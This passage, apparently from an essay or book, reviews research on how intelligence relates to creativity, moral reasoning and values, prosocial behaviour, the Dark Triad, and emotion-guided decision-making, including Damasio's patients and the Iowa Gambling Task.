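The .63 is still probably too high as a general estimate, since it comes from one fairly small sample. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) lists four other estimates, ranging from .40 to .51. A latent correlation in that range would mean that divergent thinking is related to g about as closely as number ability was in the schoolchildren the Thurstones tested. Such a correlation is much higher than we would expect if creativity were a separate intelligence, as Sternberg's theory implies it is.

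Frith and colleagues also looked for patterns of brain activity that predicted each ability. Of the connections that predicted g between brain regions, 46 per cent also predicted divergent thinking, and many of them involved networks that control attention. This fits the idea that both abilities depend on keeping a goal in mind and rejecting obvious answers. However, the scores for g and divergent thinking came from a statistical model in which the two were already highly correlated, so brain patterns that predicted one were likely to predict the other.

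### Does intelligence stop mattering above an IQ of 120?

J. P. Guilford, the American psychologist who made divergent thinking a subject of research, wrote in 1967 that a high IQ was not sufficient for it but was "almost a necessary condition". Other researchers turned this claim into the threshold hypothesis, which holds that intelligence helps creativity only up to a point, usually set at an IQ of 120. Weiss and colleagues argue that this was a mistake because the two claims are different.

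On a graph with IQ along the bottom, creativity up the side and a dot for each person, the dots fill a triangle if intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creativity. People with low IQs are all near the bottom, while people with high IQs can be anywhere from bottom to top. Average creativity can still rise steadily across the whole range of IQ. According to the threshold hypothesis, however, average creativity rises with IQ up to the threshold and then levels off, or at least rises more slowly.

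Guilford later checked this himself with his colleague Christensen. Of their graphs for 25 tasks involving the meaning of words, 20 were triangular, but the average rose without a break, so they concluded that there was no threshold.

The oldest way to test for a threshold is to divide people at an IQ of 120 and compare the correlation between IQ and creativity in the two groups. This method is biased towards finding a threshold because IQ varies less among people above 120, and a narrower range lowers the correlation. If the correlation in the whole population were .25 and there were no threshold, it would be about .21 among people below 120 and .10 among people above, by the formula for restricted range given earlier.

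Segmented regression is a better method. It finds the best-fitting pair of straight lines that meet at some IQ, then tests whether their slopes really differ. Emanuel Jauk and colleagues used it in 2013 with 297 adults. The participants thought of uses for a can, a hairdryer and a knife, and of things that can be elastic or make a noise. The slope changed at an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas, 100 for a modest standard of originality and 120 for a more demanding one, but the researchers found no such change for creative achievement.

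Weiss and colleagues looked for a threshold in two other samples, of 456 young people in Austria and 438 adults. They used segmented regression and two further methods. One checked whether creativity scores were more spread out around the straight line at some IQ levels than at others, as they might be if the true relationship were not a straight line. The other fitted the same statistical model of creativity at different IQ levels, giving most weight to people near each level, to see whether the results changed. They found no threshold with any of these methods and recommended abandoning the idea.

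Their evidence is weaker at the top of the range, where it matters most. Only 47 people in one sample and 43 in the other had IQs above 120, so the studies could easily have missed a modest change in slope. Other studies have included more gifted participants. In *Is intelligence necessary and sufficient for creativity?*, Dechaume, Mercier and colleagues (2024) tested 854 children, 238 of them with IQs above 130, and found no significant change in slope for overall IQ.

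The largest of these studies, *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026), analysed scores from 9,358 students on an enrichment programme in Hong Kong, whose average IQ was about 120. It found no significant break in the relationship at an IQ of 120, but did find one at about 102. Below that point, students named about one more use for an object for every ten extra IQ points, and above it about 0.3 more. The model with this break was only slightly better than a straight line on the researchers' main index, and the researchers counted ideas without judging their quality.

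A break can also appear when intelligence and creativity are unrelated. In *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019) simulated 400 people whose true scores for the two were almost uncorrelated. They then lowered each person's two scores by the same proportion, as illness or lack of effort might. Most people lost little, but a few lost a lot. The resulting scores had a significant break at an IQ of 120, with a correlation of .32 below it and none above.

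Sorjonen and colleagues suspected a similar problem in Jauk's data. A few participants had measured IQs around 60, which is surprising for people who volunteered through a newspaper or a university mailing list. The Hong Kong result may have the same weakness. If IQs on the programme followed a bell curve, only about one student in ten scored below 102, and some of those students may have been tired or bored during both tests.

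A straight line through the middle of the dots shows little about their upper edge, so testing whether intelligence is necessary for creativity requires another method. Necessary Condition Analysis draws a ceiling over the dots and measures the empty space above it, where people with low intelligence and high creativity would be. Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016), in *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, applied it to eight studies of 12,255 people and consistently found that intelligence was necessary but not sufficient.

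This result is less secure than it sounds, and Guilford's cautious "almost" still seems about right. Weiss and colleagues object that the method ignores sampling error and that a few unusual people can change its results. Sorjonen and colleagues add that it can indicate a strong effect merely because most people score high on the intelligence test and low on the creativity test. Few people would fall in the corner even if the two traits were unrelated. If both followed bell curves, only about one person in 1,900 would be at least two standard deviations below average in intelligence and two above average in creativity.

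### Gifted children as adults

If intelligence stopped mattering above an IQ of 120, differences among the most gifted children should not predict what they create as adults. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow have led for decades, tests this directly. The project gave children of about 12 or 13 a university entrance test designed for much older students. This test could distinguish between children in the top 1 per cent, for whom ordinary school tests are too easy.

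The children who scored highest went on to hold more patents and publish more scientific work than those who had only just reached the top 1 per cent, even though all of them were well above the supposed threshold. The type of ability also mattered. Frith and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Harrison Kell, Lubinski, Benbow and a colleague as evidence that spatial ability contributes to patents and publications. Standard admissions tests, which concentrate on words and numbers, could therefore miss some future inventors.

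Patents and publications are more convincing evidence of creativity than a list of uses for a brick, but they come mainly from people in scientific and technical careers. The ability behind high scores may have helped some of these children enter such careers, as well as have better ideas once there. The results also provide little evidence about poets or musicians.

In the general population, childhood intelligence predicts creative achievement much less well. Karwowski and colleagues describe a study that tested children at 11 and 13 and asked them at 52 about their creative achievements. Scores on a reasoning test had a correlation of .05 with total achievement among 1,594 people. The correlation for a broader intelligence test was .09 among 255 people and was not statistically significant.

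These results are compatible with those from the gifted children. An inventory that adds up scores for cookery, dance and science will show little effect of intelligence in a population where most people score close to zero, even if intelligence matters a great deal to the few who become inventors or scientists. Karwowski and colleagues excluded gifted students and studies that used admissions tests from their meta-analysis, so their average of .16 does not reflect this evidence.

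### Openness to experience

Many highly intelligent people never try to create anything. The personality trait most relevant to whether they do is openness to experience, which includes curiosity about ideas and interest in art and beauty. It is a tendency rather than an ability, and psychologists usually measure it with questionnaires.

*A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* (2019) found that, among 1,276 American adults, intelligence was more strongly related to creative achievement in people who were higher in openness. This may be because openness leads people to take up creative work and intelligence then affects how well they do it. A very intelligent person with no interest in new ideas may achieve no more creatively than a less intelligent one. If so, a correlation across everyone understates how much intelligence matters among people who do creative work.

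The relevant kind of openness was sensitivity to beauty in the arts and interest in ideas in the sciences. Two people with the same IQ may therefore create very different things, or nothing, depending on what attracts them.

Openness may also help people develop the ability to think creatively. *Predictors of Change in Creative Thinking Abilities in Young People* followed people in adolescence and early adulthood and found that openness at the start predicted later change in how original their best ideas were. Creative hobbies predicted change in the number of ideas they produced. The study suggests encouraging both. But young people who are already becoming more inventive may seek out new experiences and take up creative hobbies, so only an experiment could show whether encouragement works.

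## Moral reasoning, moral values and moral conduct

Psychologists have studied how people reason about moral problems, what they value and how they behave. Each relates differently to intelligence, so a single correlation for "morality" would be misleading.

### Kohlberg's stages

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral reasoning by interviewing people about invented dilemmas. In the best-known one, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing medicine from a druggist. Kohlberg was more interested in the reasons people gave than in whether they thought Heinz should steal it.

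He sorted these reasons into six stages in three levels. *Sex Differences in Moral Reasoning* (Dunkel, Gladden and Mathes, 2016) describes these levels. At the preconventional level, people judge an act by its results, such as praise or punishment. They might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison. At the conventional level, people have adopted the values of those around them, and think that breaking the law is wrong even if nobody finds out. At the postconventional level, they appeal to principles that they think are valid whatever their group or its leaders believe, and these principles may justify breaking an unjust law.

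Kohlberg built his theory on Jean Piaget's work on how children's thinking develops. Later stages require more complex thought, so he expected intelligent people to be more likely to reach them, though he thought moral reasoning would remain largely distinct from intelligence. In a 1984 review of the evidence, he estimated the correlation between the two at .30 to .50. At those values, if people are paired at random, the more intelligent person reasons at a higher moral stage in about 60 to 67 per cent of pairs. The correlation is about as strong as the one between intelligence and understanding emotions.

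Calling one stage higher than another is a moral claim as well as a psychological one. Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg, whose original sample was entirely male, undervalued reasoning about care and relationships. Kohlberg later conceded that his first scoring system may have done so. Most studies have found no difference between the sexes in average score, and some have found that women score slightly higher.

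The theory also covers only part of morality. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *DIT2*, defend Kohlberg's general approach but think it applies better to laws, rights and institutions than to friends and family. Few people want a mother to be as impartial as a judge should be. A high score is therefore better evidence of how someone thinks about a fair society than of how they treat the people close to them.

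### How the Defining Issues Test works

Most research on moral reasoning and intelligence uses the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest and his colleagues published in 1974 as a quick alternative to Kohlberg's interviews. They came to distrust interviews because people can't observe the mental processes behind their own judgements, just as a three-year-old who speaks well can't state the rules of grammar. They also noticed that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, while Gilligan's sounded like feminists.

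The original test has six dilemmas, including Heinz's. Each comes with 12 questions that someone might consider when deciding, though a few are nonsense. For Heinz, these could include whether he would go to prison, whether people should uphold the law, and whether a right to property can outweigh a life. The questions are deliberately brief so that they appeal mainly to people who already think along those lines.

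People rate how important each question is, then rank the four most important. Their first choice gets four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. The P score is the percentage of all points that go to postconventional questions. If someone's first and third choices in the Heinz dilemma are postconventional, those questions get six of the ten points, and the same pattern in every dilemma would give a P score of 60.

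Rest and colleagues revised the test in 1999 to use five dilemmas and a new score that also goes up when people reject less sophisticated questions. They gave it to 200 people. The average score was 20.5 among 14- and 15-year-olds, 30.6 among new college students, 40.4 among final-year students and 53.3 among graduate and professional students, most of whom were training as dentists.

Education seems to matter a great deal. In samples with a wide range of schooling, it accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in scores on the original test (a correlation of about .55 to .71). A review of a dozen studies found that students gained about 0.8 standard deviations between their first and last years of college. Their general intelligence is unlikely to have risen nearly as much, so they were probably learning something more specific, such as how to think about rights and institutions.

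The Defining Issues Test scores people on what they consider important, and unlike an intelligence test, it has no right answers. Someone who fully understands an argument from rights but thinks that obeying the law matters more will get a lower score, so the test partly measures ability and partly measures moral outlook. Scores on the original test typically correlate with political attitudes at .40 to .60, which is at least as strong as their correlation with intelligence.

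Some critics have concluded that the test mainly measures how liberal people are. In the 1999 study, scores on the revised test correlated .50 with support for civil liberties, and .51 after the researchers controlled for religious fundamentalism and self-described liberalism. The test therefore measures more than how liberal people say they are. But a correlation with support for rights is not very surprising, because the test gives points for appeals to rights.

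### Moral reasoning or verbal ability?

The Defining Issues Test asks people to compare 72 short, cryptic questions, so it could also be a test of reading. *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability?* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) examines this possibility in two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5 per cent for intellectual ability. These adolescents scored higher than average people of their own age, and even than college students four or five years older.

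The researchers compared several explanations for the gifted group's advantage and concluded that it came from superior verbal ability. They found no support for the test measuring anything distinct from verbal ability. They advised anyone studying moral reasoning to measure verbal ability as well, and suggested the same precaution for measures of creativity.

Stephen Thoma and Pitt Derryberry, with Rest and Narvaez, defended the test. According to Rest and colleagues, they found that its scores still predict political opinions, responses to moral education and the other outcomes it is supposed to predict, after accounting for verbal ability and general intelligence. Most of this evidence came from people who had developed the test. Bryan and Mayer noticed in research on emotional intelligence that a second test can improve a prediction without measuring a new ability, and the same weakness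 applies here. A measure of moral outlook would help to predict opinions on abortion even if it did not measure how well people reason.

*Assessing the relationship among Defining Issues Test scores* (Derryberry, Jones and colleagues, 2007) reports a later study in which 117 people took the moral reasoning test and an intelligence test with separate fluid and crystallised scores. The statistical model supported treating moral reasoning and intelligence as distinct, though they overlapped considerably. Crystallised intelligence predicted moral scores, while fluid intelligence made almost no difference except at more advanced levels of moral judgement. Similarly, in the research on emotional intelligence, scores on tests of recognising and understanding feelings correlated with vocabulary and general knowledge.

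Both sides could be largely right. Verbal ability may explain why gifted adolescents outscore their classmates, while differences between people with equally good vocabularies may reflect their education and moral outlook. In that case, Kohlberg's .30 to .50 is a fair estimate of the correlation between scores and intelligence, but some of it comes from reading and general knowledge rather than from a special skill at moral thinking.

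Results vary widely between individual studies. Dunkel and colleagues used data on 106 young people who took an intelligence test at 11 and the Defining Issues Test at 14. The correlation between the two scores was .56 for boys but only .11 for girls. With just over 50 of each, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .34 to .72 for boys and from −.16 to .37 for girls, so the difference needs confirming in a larger sample.

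*Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a historical review, describes a German study of 129 children aged six to eight that found no correlation between intelligence and moral thinking. The children looked at picture stories about acts such as stealing and refusing to share, then explained how someone who did these things would feel. This task may not have required much reasoning, and it was quite different from Rest's test. The review also criticises studies that compare "gifted" pupils with others without saying what the gifted pupils were good at. Some schools select pupils on teachers' recommendations, which may depend on good behaviour as well as ability.

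### Intelligence and moral dilemmas

Even if intelligent people give more sophisticated reasons, they may reach the same conclusions as other people. Psychologists have studied this with dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others. Accepting the sacrifice because it has the best outcome is a consequentialist judgement, while rejecting it because it violates a person's rights or a duty not to harm is a deontological one.

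According to an influential theory by Joshua Greene and his colleagues, deontological judgements come from a fast emotional reaction and consequentialist ones from slower deliberation. If so, people who are better at deliberating might make more consequentialist judgements. Earlier studies tested this with riddles whose obvious answers are wrong. The correlation between riddle scores and consequentialist judgement ranged from .39 in a sample of 41 people to zero in a sample of 246. But solving the riddles takes both the ability to find the right answer and the motivation to keep thinking, so researchers can't use the scores to separate the two.

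In *Bright mind, moral mind?*, Bostyn, De keersmaecker and colleagues measured ability more directly in 675 people. In two studies, Belgian students had 12 minutes to solve as many of 45 logic problems as they could. In a third, North American adults recruited online chose synonyms for ten words. Most participants then rated how appropriate it would be to make or refuse a sacrifice in ten dilemmas.

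One group of students answered pairs of dilemmas instead. They might decide whether to torture someone to stop a bomb exploding, and whether to torture someone to stop him vandalising a bus stop. A person who accepts torture in both cases isn't weighing the consequences, so comparing the answers separates concern for outcomes from a general willingness to do harm.

Intelligence correlated at −.02 with consequentialist judgement and .04 with deontological judgement. The researchers calculated that the data supported no relationship about seven times more strongly than the positive relationship they had expected, although this figure ranged from under 3 to about 200 depending on their starting assumptions. The three studies also differed somewhat. The researchers suggest that motivation explains the correlations in earlier work, perhaps because people who like to think take longer to answer,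 which gives their first emotional reaction time to weaken.

Philosophers disagree about which answers to these dilemmas are right, so a correlation in either direction would not have shown that intelligent people have better morals. The lack of one still bears on the realist's hope that better understanding leads people to the same moral truth. If these dilemmas have correct answers, more intelligent people are apparently no more likely than others to agree on them, at least when the choices are hypothetical and the outcomes are certain.

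### What weaker moral foundations mean

Researchers use dilemmas to study how people judge particular cases, and questionnaires about values to study what matters to people in general. One of the best-known questionnaires comes from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. They think most moral judgements begin as gut reactions, and that people usually find reasons for them afterwards. The current questionnaire covers six sources of such reactions: care for those who suffer, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, respect for authority, and purity.

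Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates compared 1,320 British adults' scores on this questionnaire with their results on tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. Dolan (2025) reports in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* that people with higher ability endorsed all six foundations less strongly. The correlations were modest, but the pattern was nearly the same in the first sample of 463 people and the second of 857, for which the researchers had preregistered their hypotheses. It was also the same for men and women. Higher verbal ability had an additional link with lower purity scores.

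Zakharin and Bates also considered that intelligence might strengthen every foundation, strengthen care and equality while weakening the rest, or have no effect. They think analytic thinking weakens people's trust in their moral intuitions. If so, intelligence would make people question their values but would not improve those values.

In a separate paper, *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2026) found that scores for care cluster near the top of the scale and scores for purity near the bottom. Someone who scores a little below average on care probably still values it highly, so a lower score doesn't mean that they are callous. Someone who scores below average on purity, however, may reject it almost completely.

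People's style of answering could also produce the pattern. Someone asked whether loyalty to one's group is important might agree strongly, or might think of exceptions and agree only moderately. If people who are good at reasoning think of more exceptions, they will score lower on every foundation, even if they behave just as well as others. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire suggests. A study would need to observe behaviour, or ask people who know the participants, to tell weaker values from more cautious answers.

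Other studies have found that intelligence is related to which values people put first. PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self directedness and benevolence study finds* reports that people with higher general intelligence placed more emphasis on independence, kindness to those close to them and concern for everyone's welfare, and less on security, tradition and conformity. Crystallised intelligence accounted for the links with kindness and concern for others, while fluid intelligence was related only to caring less about security and tradition. These findings need not conflict with Zakharin and Bates's result, because someone can rate every value lower than other people do and still put kindness above tradition.

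*Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* reports a similar pattern for prejudice. In two British datasets covering 15,874 people, those who had lower general intelligence as children expressed more racist attitudes as adults. Conservative ideology statistically explained most of the link. Singer might see this as evidence that reasoning widens people's concern for others, but more intelligent children could also have learned tolerance from their teachers and friends.

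Some evidence suggests that education affects which values go with intelligence. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) describes a study in which parents answered questions about obscenity, religious authority and strict discipline. Among those who had attended college, higher ability strongly predicted rejecting traditional norms, and more years of schooling strengthened the link. Intelligent people may absorb the values they are taught more quickly. If so, intelligence could go with quite different values in a society whose universities taught obedience.

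### Giving, voting and driving a greener car

People can express values on a questionnaire without acting on them. The largest study of intelligence and helpful behaviour, *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025), instead used official records on 1.2 million Swedes. Nearly all were men who had taken an ability test at about 18, when military enlistment was compulsory. Good scores led to more attractive positions, so the men had a reason to try hard. Decades later, the researchers checked whether they had given to charity, voted, or owned an environmentally friendly car.

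Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* reports that each standard deviation of intelligence went with a 40 per cent higher likelihood of giving, 31 per cent for voting and 14 per cent for owning such a car, all relative to the average. In the working paper, where the figures are nearly the same, Elinder and Erixson report that for each standard deviation the share of men who gave rose by 7.1 percentage points, from about 17 in 100 to about 24. The share who voted rose by 12.8 points, from about 43 in 100 to about 56.

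Dividing these increases by the standard deviation of the behaviour turns them into correlations. If 17.3 per cent of men give, the standard deviation is the square root of .173 × .827, or about .38, so an increase of .071 becomes a correlation of .071 ÷ .38, or about .19. The table gives the correlations for the other behaviours and shows what remained when the researchers compared twin brothers with each other.

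| Behaviour | Rise per SD of ability, all men | Approximate correlation | Rise per SD, between twin brothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | .19 | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | .26 | 11% |
| Owning a greener car | 14% | .05 | 13% |

The correlations for giving and voting are about as strong as those between intelligence and divergent thinking. The correlation for cars is close to zero, though even a tiny correlation is statistically significant in a sample of more than a million people.

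Comparing twins helps because intelligent people often have educated parents, who may also teach them to give and vote. Twin brothers usually share their parents, home and school, so these can't explain why the brother with the higher score gives more. In 70 per cent of the 5,890 pairs, the brothers' scores differed by at least one point on a nine-point scale. The researchers also adjusted for an assessment of each man's personality at enlistment.

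The link with voting fell by more than half, which suggests that family background explains much of it. Most of the link with giving remained. The comparison still can't prove that intelligence causes generosity, because something that happened to only one twin, such as a serious illness or making a better friend at school, could have affected both his test score and his later behaviour.

Differences in the men's income are unlikely to be the main explanation, even though intelligent people tend to earn more and can give money away more easily. The results for twins barely changed when the researchers also allowed for income, education, marriage and children. Erixson said in the university's announcement that education plays an important role, but that intelligence has an influence of its own.

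It is harder to tell whether these acts measure goodness. A man counted as a donor if he made at least one registered gift of 200 kronor (about 20 dollars) or more in four years. A gift was registered only if he gave the charity his personal identity number, usually to get a tax reduction. The tax records covered only 47 per cent of the money that people and organisations gave to the approved charities, because they left out bequests and small or anonymous gifts. A man who gave only by putting cash in a collecting tin every week would therefore have counted as a non-donor.

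Voting is even more ambiguous. Elinder and Erixson used the 2009 European Parliament election, in which fewer than half of Swedes voted. Voting probably shows an interest in politics more than concern for others, and a vote for a cruel policy counts the same as a vote for a kind one. People may also choose a greener car because they like new technology. The researchers don't claim that any of these acts is mainly unselfish, and they accept that less intelligent people may help as much or more in other ways, such as volunteering.

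They did find a correlation of about .15 between intelligence and self-reported altruism among 581 men, which fits the results for giving. But laboratory games have given mixed results. In the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much to share with a stranger. Of the nine studies of this and similar games that Elinder and Erixson cite, three found that more intelligent people were more generous, four found that they were less generous and two found no relationship.

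In one of those four studies, intelligent people were more likely to betray their partner in a game played only once. People who betray someone they will never meet again don't risk revenge or damage to their reputation. But public generosity can bring admiration and favours, and intelligent people may be better at seeing this. The Swedish results could therefore come partly from good planning, which both views of intelligence and values would predict.

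Upbringing can also change how strongly intelligence is linked to trust in other people. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* examined this link among 24,140 British adults. Those with higher cognitive ability were more trusting, but according to PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting*, the link was about half as strong among people who had grown up with disadvantages. Perhaps intelligent children in dangerous neighbourhoods learn that they have good reason to be careful.

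### Crime and dishonesty

Most research on bad behaviour links it to lower intelligence. Elinder and Erixson cite several studies in which people with lower intelligence were more likely to commit crimes. In one of them, Thomas Frisell and colleagues examined whether family background could explain the link, since poverty and neglect might lower test scores and also lead to crime.

Crime is an imperfect measure of bad character too. Police and court records show only who was caught, and intelligent criminals may be better at avoiding capture. People who do badly at school also have fewer ways to earn a good living, so they have less to lose by breaking the law. And some bad conduct isn't criminal. An executive may underpay hundreds of workers without committing a crime.

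Tests of honesty avoid some of these problems. *Intelligence and Moral Development* describes research by Hartshorne and May, published in 1930, which tested whether more than 10,000 pupils aged 8 to 16 would lie, cheat and steal. A 1941 article by Wiggam reported that the more intelligent pupils were more honest, but gave no information about how reliable the tests were. A child who knows the answers also has less reason to cheat. Wiggam thought bright children choose the right conduct because they see that it "promises the best consequences", but that motive seems closer to prudence than to virtue.

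### Are manipulative people cleverer?

Psychologists have tested whether malevolent people tend to be highly intelligent, as villains in fiction often are, by studying three personality traits called the Dark Triad. Narcissism is a sense of superiority and a need for admiration. Machiavellianism is a cold readiness to manipulate others. Psychopathy combines a lack of remorse and empathy with impulsive, antisocial behaviour.

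O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, tested two opposing hypotheses about how intelligence relates to the Dark Triad traits. The "evil genius" hypothesis predicts that more intelligent people have higher levels of these traits, perhaps because they are better at escaping the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis predicts that less intelligent people have higher levels, because they use manipulation to make up for a lack of other talents. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, the average correlations between intelligence and the three traits ranged from −.05 to .03, which supported neither hypothesis.

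*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) later combined 143 studies, including many of prisoners, whom O'Boyle and colleagues had excluded. The average correlation with intelligence was .02 for both narcissism and Machiavellianism, and −.08 for psychopathy. The negative correlation came mainly from the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy. Superficial charm and manipulation, the traits of the stereotypical evil genius, were unrelated to intelligence. Another meta-analysis, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, separated psychopathy from disorders that researchers often confuse with it, and also found only a small negative relationship between psychopathy and intelligence.

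Two results conflict with this. When Michels pooled the original data from seven studies, the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −.32 among 966 people, although it was around −.1 in most of the separate studies. Michels suggests that a narrow range of scores within each study may have hidden a stronger relationship. But pooling can also create a correlation if the groups with the highest psychopathy scores have the lowest average intelligence for some other reason. The much larger meta-analysis is probably more reliable.

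The other exception is an online study of 701 people, *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024). The researchers found that IQ correlated −.20 with narcissism and −.24 with sadism, which they measured instead of psychopathy, but only −.02 with Machiavellianism. They say they are unsure why their figures differ from those in the meta-analyses.

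Most of these studies outside prisons used questionnaires, and people may not admit to being manipulative. If intelligent people were better at hiding it, a real positive correlation could look like zero. O'Boyle and colleagues recommend ratings by coworkers or friends, which would help to settle this. On present evidence, intelligence barely predicts whether a person is manipulative or vain.

### From judgement to action

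Higher intelligence could lead to better behaviour by improving moral reasoning, but the link between moral reasoning and behaviour is less reliable than it seems. Rest and colleagues cite a review in which scores on the Defining Issues Test were significantly related to 32 of 47 measures of helpful behaviour and professional decisions, with no statistically significant link for the other 15. That is far more links than chance would produce, but the count doesn't show how strong they were.

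Haidt's theory offers one explanation. If people usually find reasons for a moral judgement after making it, good reasoners may mostly be better at defending what they already wanted to do. For example, an official who reasons well can probably give a better excuse for taking a bribe than one who reasons poorly.

Rest explained the gap differently, by treating reasoning as only one of four things that moral behaviour needs. A person must also notice that a situation raises a moral issue, care more about doing right than about competing goals, and have the strength of character to follow through. Someone who reasons well can still fail at any of the other three.

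*Intelligence and Moral Development* retells the case of Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections centre who swore at a staff member when she tried to inspect his bag. The bag held photographs of his grandmother, which he was afraid of losing. His peers understood this, but pointed out that he had never considered her side. She was following the centre's rules, and he had no reason to think she would take the photographs. Mac had assumed the worst about her, a mistake that a test of abstract reasoning would not have detected.

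The same review describes people who suffered damage to the front of the brain before they were 16 months old. They grew up with normal language and intelligence, but shoplifted, behaved in sexually aggressive ways and did not respond to punishment. Unlike the adult patients Roskies discussed, they had never properly learned moral rules, so their moral reasoning may have been impaired as well as their conduct. Their cases still show that normal intelligence is not enough for sound moral reasoning or conduct.

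The psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed research on moral reasoning and action in 1980 and thought that a person's identity often links the two. Someone who sees honesty as part of who she is will find it harder to act dishonestly than someone who merely agrees that honesty is right, because she would be betraying herself. Guo and colleagues (2019) studied whether empathy and this kind of moral identity could explain why intelligent people are more helpful. If they do, a less intelligent person who has both may be more likely to help than a brilliant person who has neither.

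## Whether good decisions need emotion, and what IQ tests leave out

People who find a purely rational idea of intelligence too narrow may have either of two complaints. One is that an agent without emotions would make bad decisions however well it could reason. The other is that IQ tests leave out good judgement, which is itself part of rationality. Most of the evidence about the role of emotion in decisions comes from people with brain damage.

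### Patients who reason well and choose badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region also damaged in Roskies's amoralists. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients who had been intelligent, creative and successful. After the damage, they had trouble planning a working day and chose unsuitable friends, partners and activities, often losing money and social standing as a result. Yet their IQ, memory, language, attention and logic were normal.

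One of them, known as E.V.R., had a perfect score on a difficult card-sorting test. He also solved social problems and ethical dilemmas about as well as healthy people if someone described them to him in words. But in his own life he repeatedly acted against his interests and did not learn from the results.

Damasio noticed that these patients also showed and felt little emotion where most people would. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes offering one of them two possible dates for his next appointment. The man spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each date, then accepted at once when Damasio picked one. The day before, the man had driven calmly over ice, past drivers who had braked in panic and skidded.

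Damasio's explanation is the somatic (bodily) marker hypothesis. When an experience turns out well or badly, the body reacts, and the ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and the reaction. Through this link, a similar situation later revives the reaction, either in the body itself or only in the brain regions that represent the body. The revived reaction marks an option as good or bad, and a person may notice it as a gut feeling or be influenced by it unawares. She can then drop most of the bad options early and reason carefully about the few that remain. Without markers, all the options look about equally good, and she has to work through every one.

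To test this, Damasio and his colleagues measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. The patients reacted normally to a sudden loud noise, so their bodies could still respond. But they did not react to pictures of disasters and mutilated bodies, where a response depends on the meaning of the scene. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain responded clearly to the same pictures.

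### The Iowa Gambling Task

Ordinary laboratory tests did not detect the patients' problem, so Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a game that would. In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), they gave each player $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Every card won something, but some also carried a penalty. The players didn't know when penalties would come or that the game would stop after 100 cards.

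| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, $1,250 in all | $250 loss |
| B | $100 | Rare but large, $1,250 in all | $250 loss |
| C | $50 | Frequent, $250 in all | $250 gain |
| D | $50 | Rare but larger, $250 in all | $250 gain |

Ten cards from deck A win $1,000 and cost $1,250. Ten from deck C win only $500 but cost $250. At these rates, taking 80 cards from A and B would cost a player the whole loan, while taking 80 from C and D would double it.

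The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, then gradually moved to C and D. Nine patients with damage to other parts of the brain did just as well. The six patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B. E.V.R. played the game four times over six months and never improved.

Players couldn't solve the game by arithmetic. Even healthy people with excellent memories and high IQs could not work out how much they gained or lost from each deck when asked to keep track aloud. This made the game more like choosing a business partner than answering an IQ question.

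To test whether the patients were unusually greedy for rewards or did not mind penalties, the researchers reversed the game so that the penalties came first and the rewards later. In this version, the patients seemed to give too much weight to the penalties. Bechara and colleagues concluded that immediate results, good or bad, controlled the patients' choices.

### Did the players already know?

The most famous result came three years later. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the same group reported that healthy players began to choose well before they could explain which decks were better. They also began to sweat slightly before taking a card from a deck they did not yet know was bad. The patients never showed this response before choosing, although they reacted when they lost money. Some of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept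 choosing them.

The researchers had stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. On average, players had a hunch about the decks by the 50th card and could explain the game by the 80th.

Such open questions can miss a lot, because people may keep quiet about ideas they are not yet sure of. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) asked 20 students much more specific questions. The students had to rate every deck, estimate what it would win or lose on average, and name the one they would choose if they had to stay with it. When first questioned, after only 20 cards, most students correctly identified one of the decks that had done best so far as the best, and their answers were better than their play. When the researchers put the original open questions to another 20 students,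 they obtained much the same results as in 1997.

If players know which decks are bad, their sweating may result from that knowledge rather than guide them to it. The sweating may also reflect how much a deck's results vary rather than how bad the deck is. The bad decks usually vary more, but Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks did. People then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still favored them.

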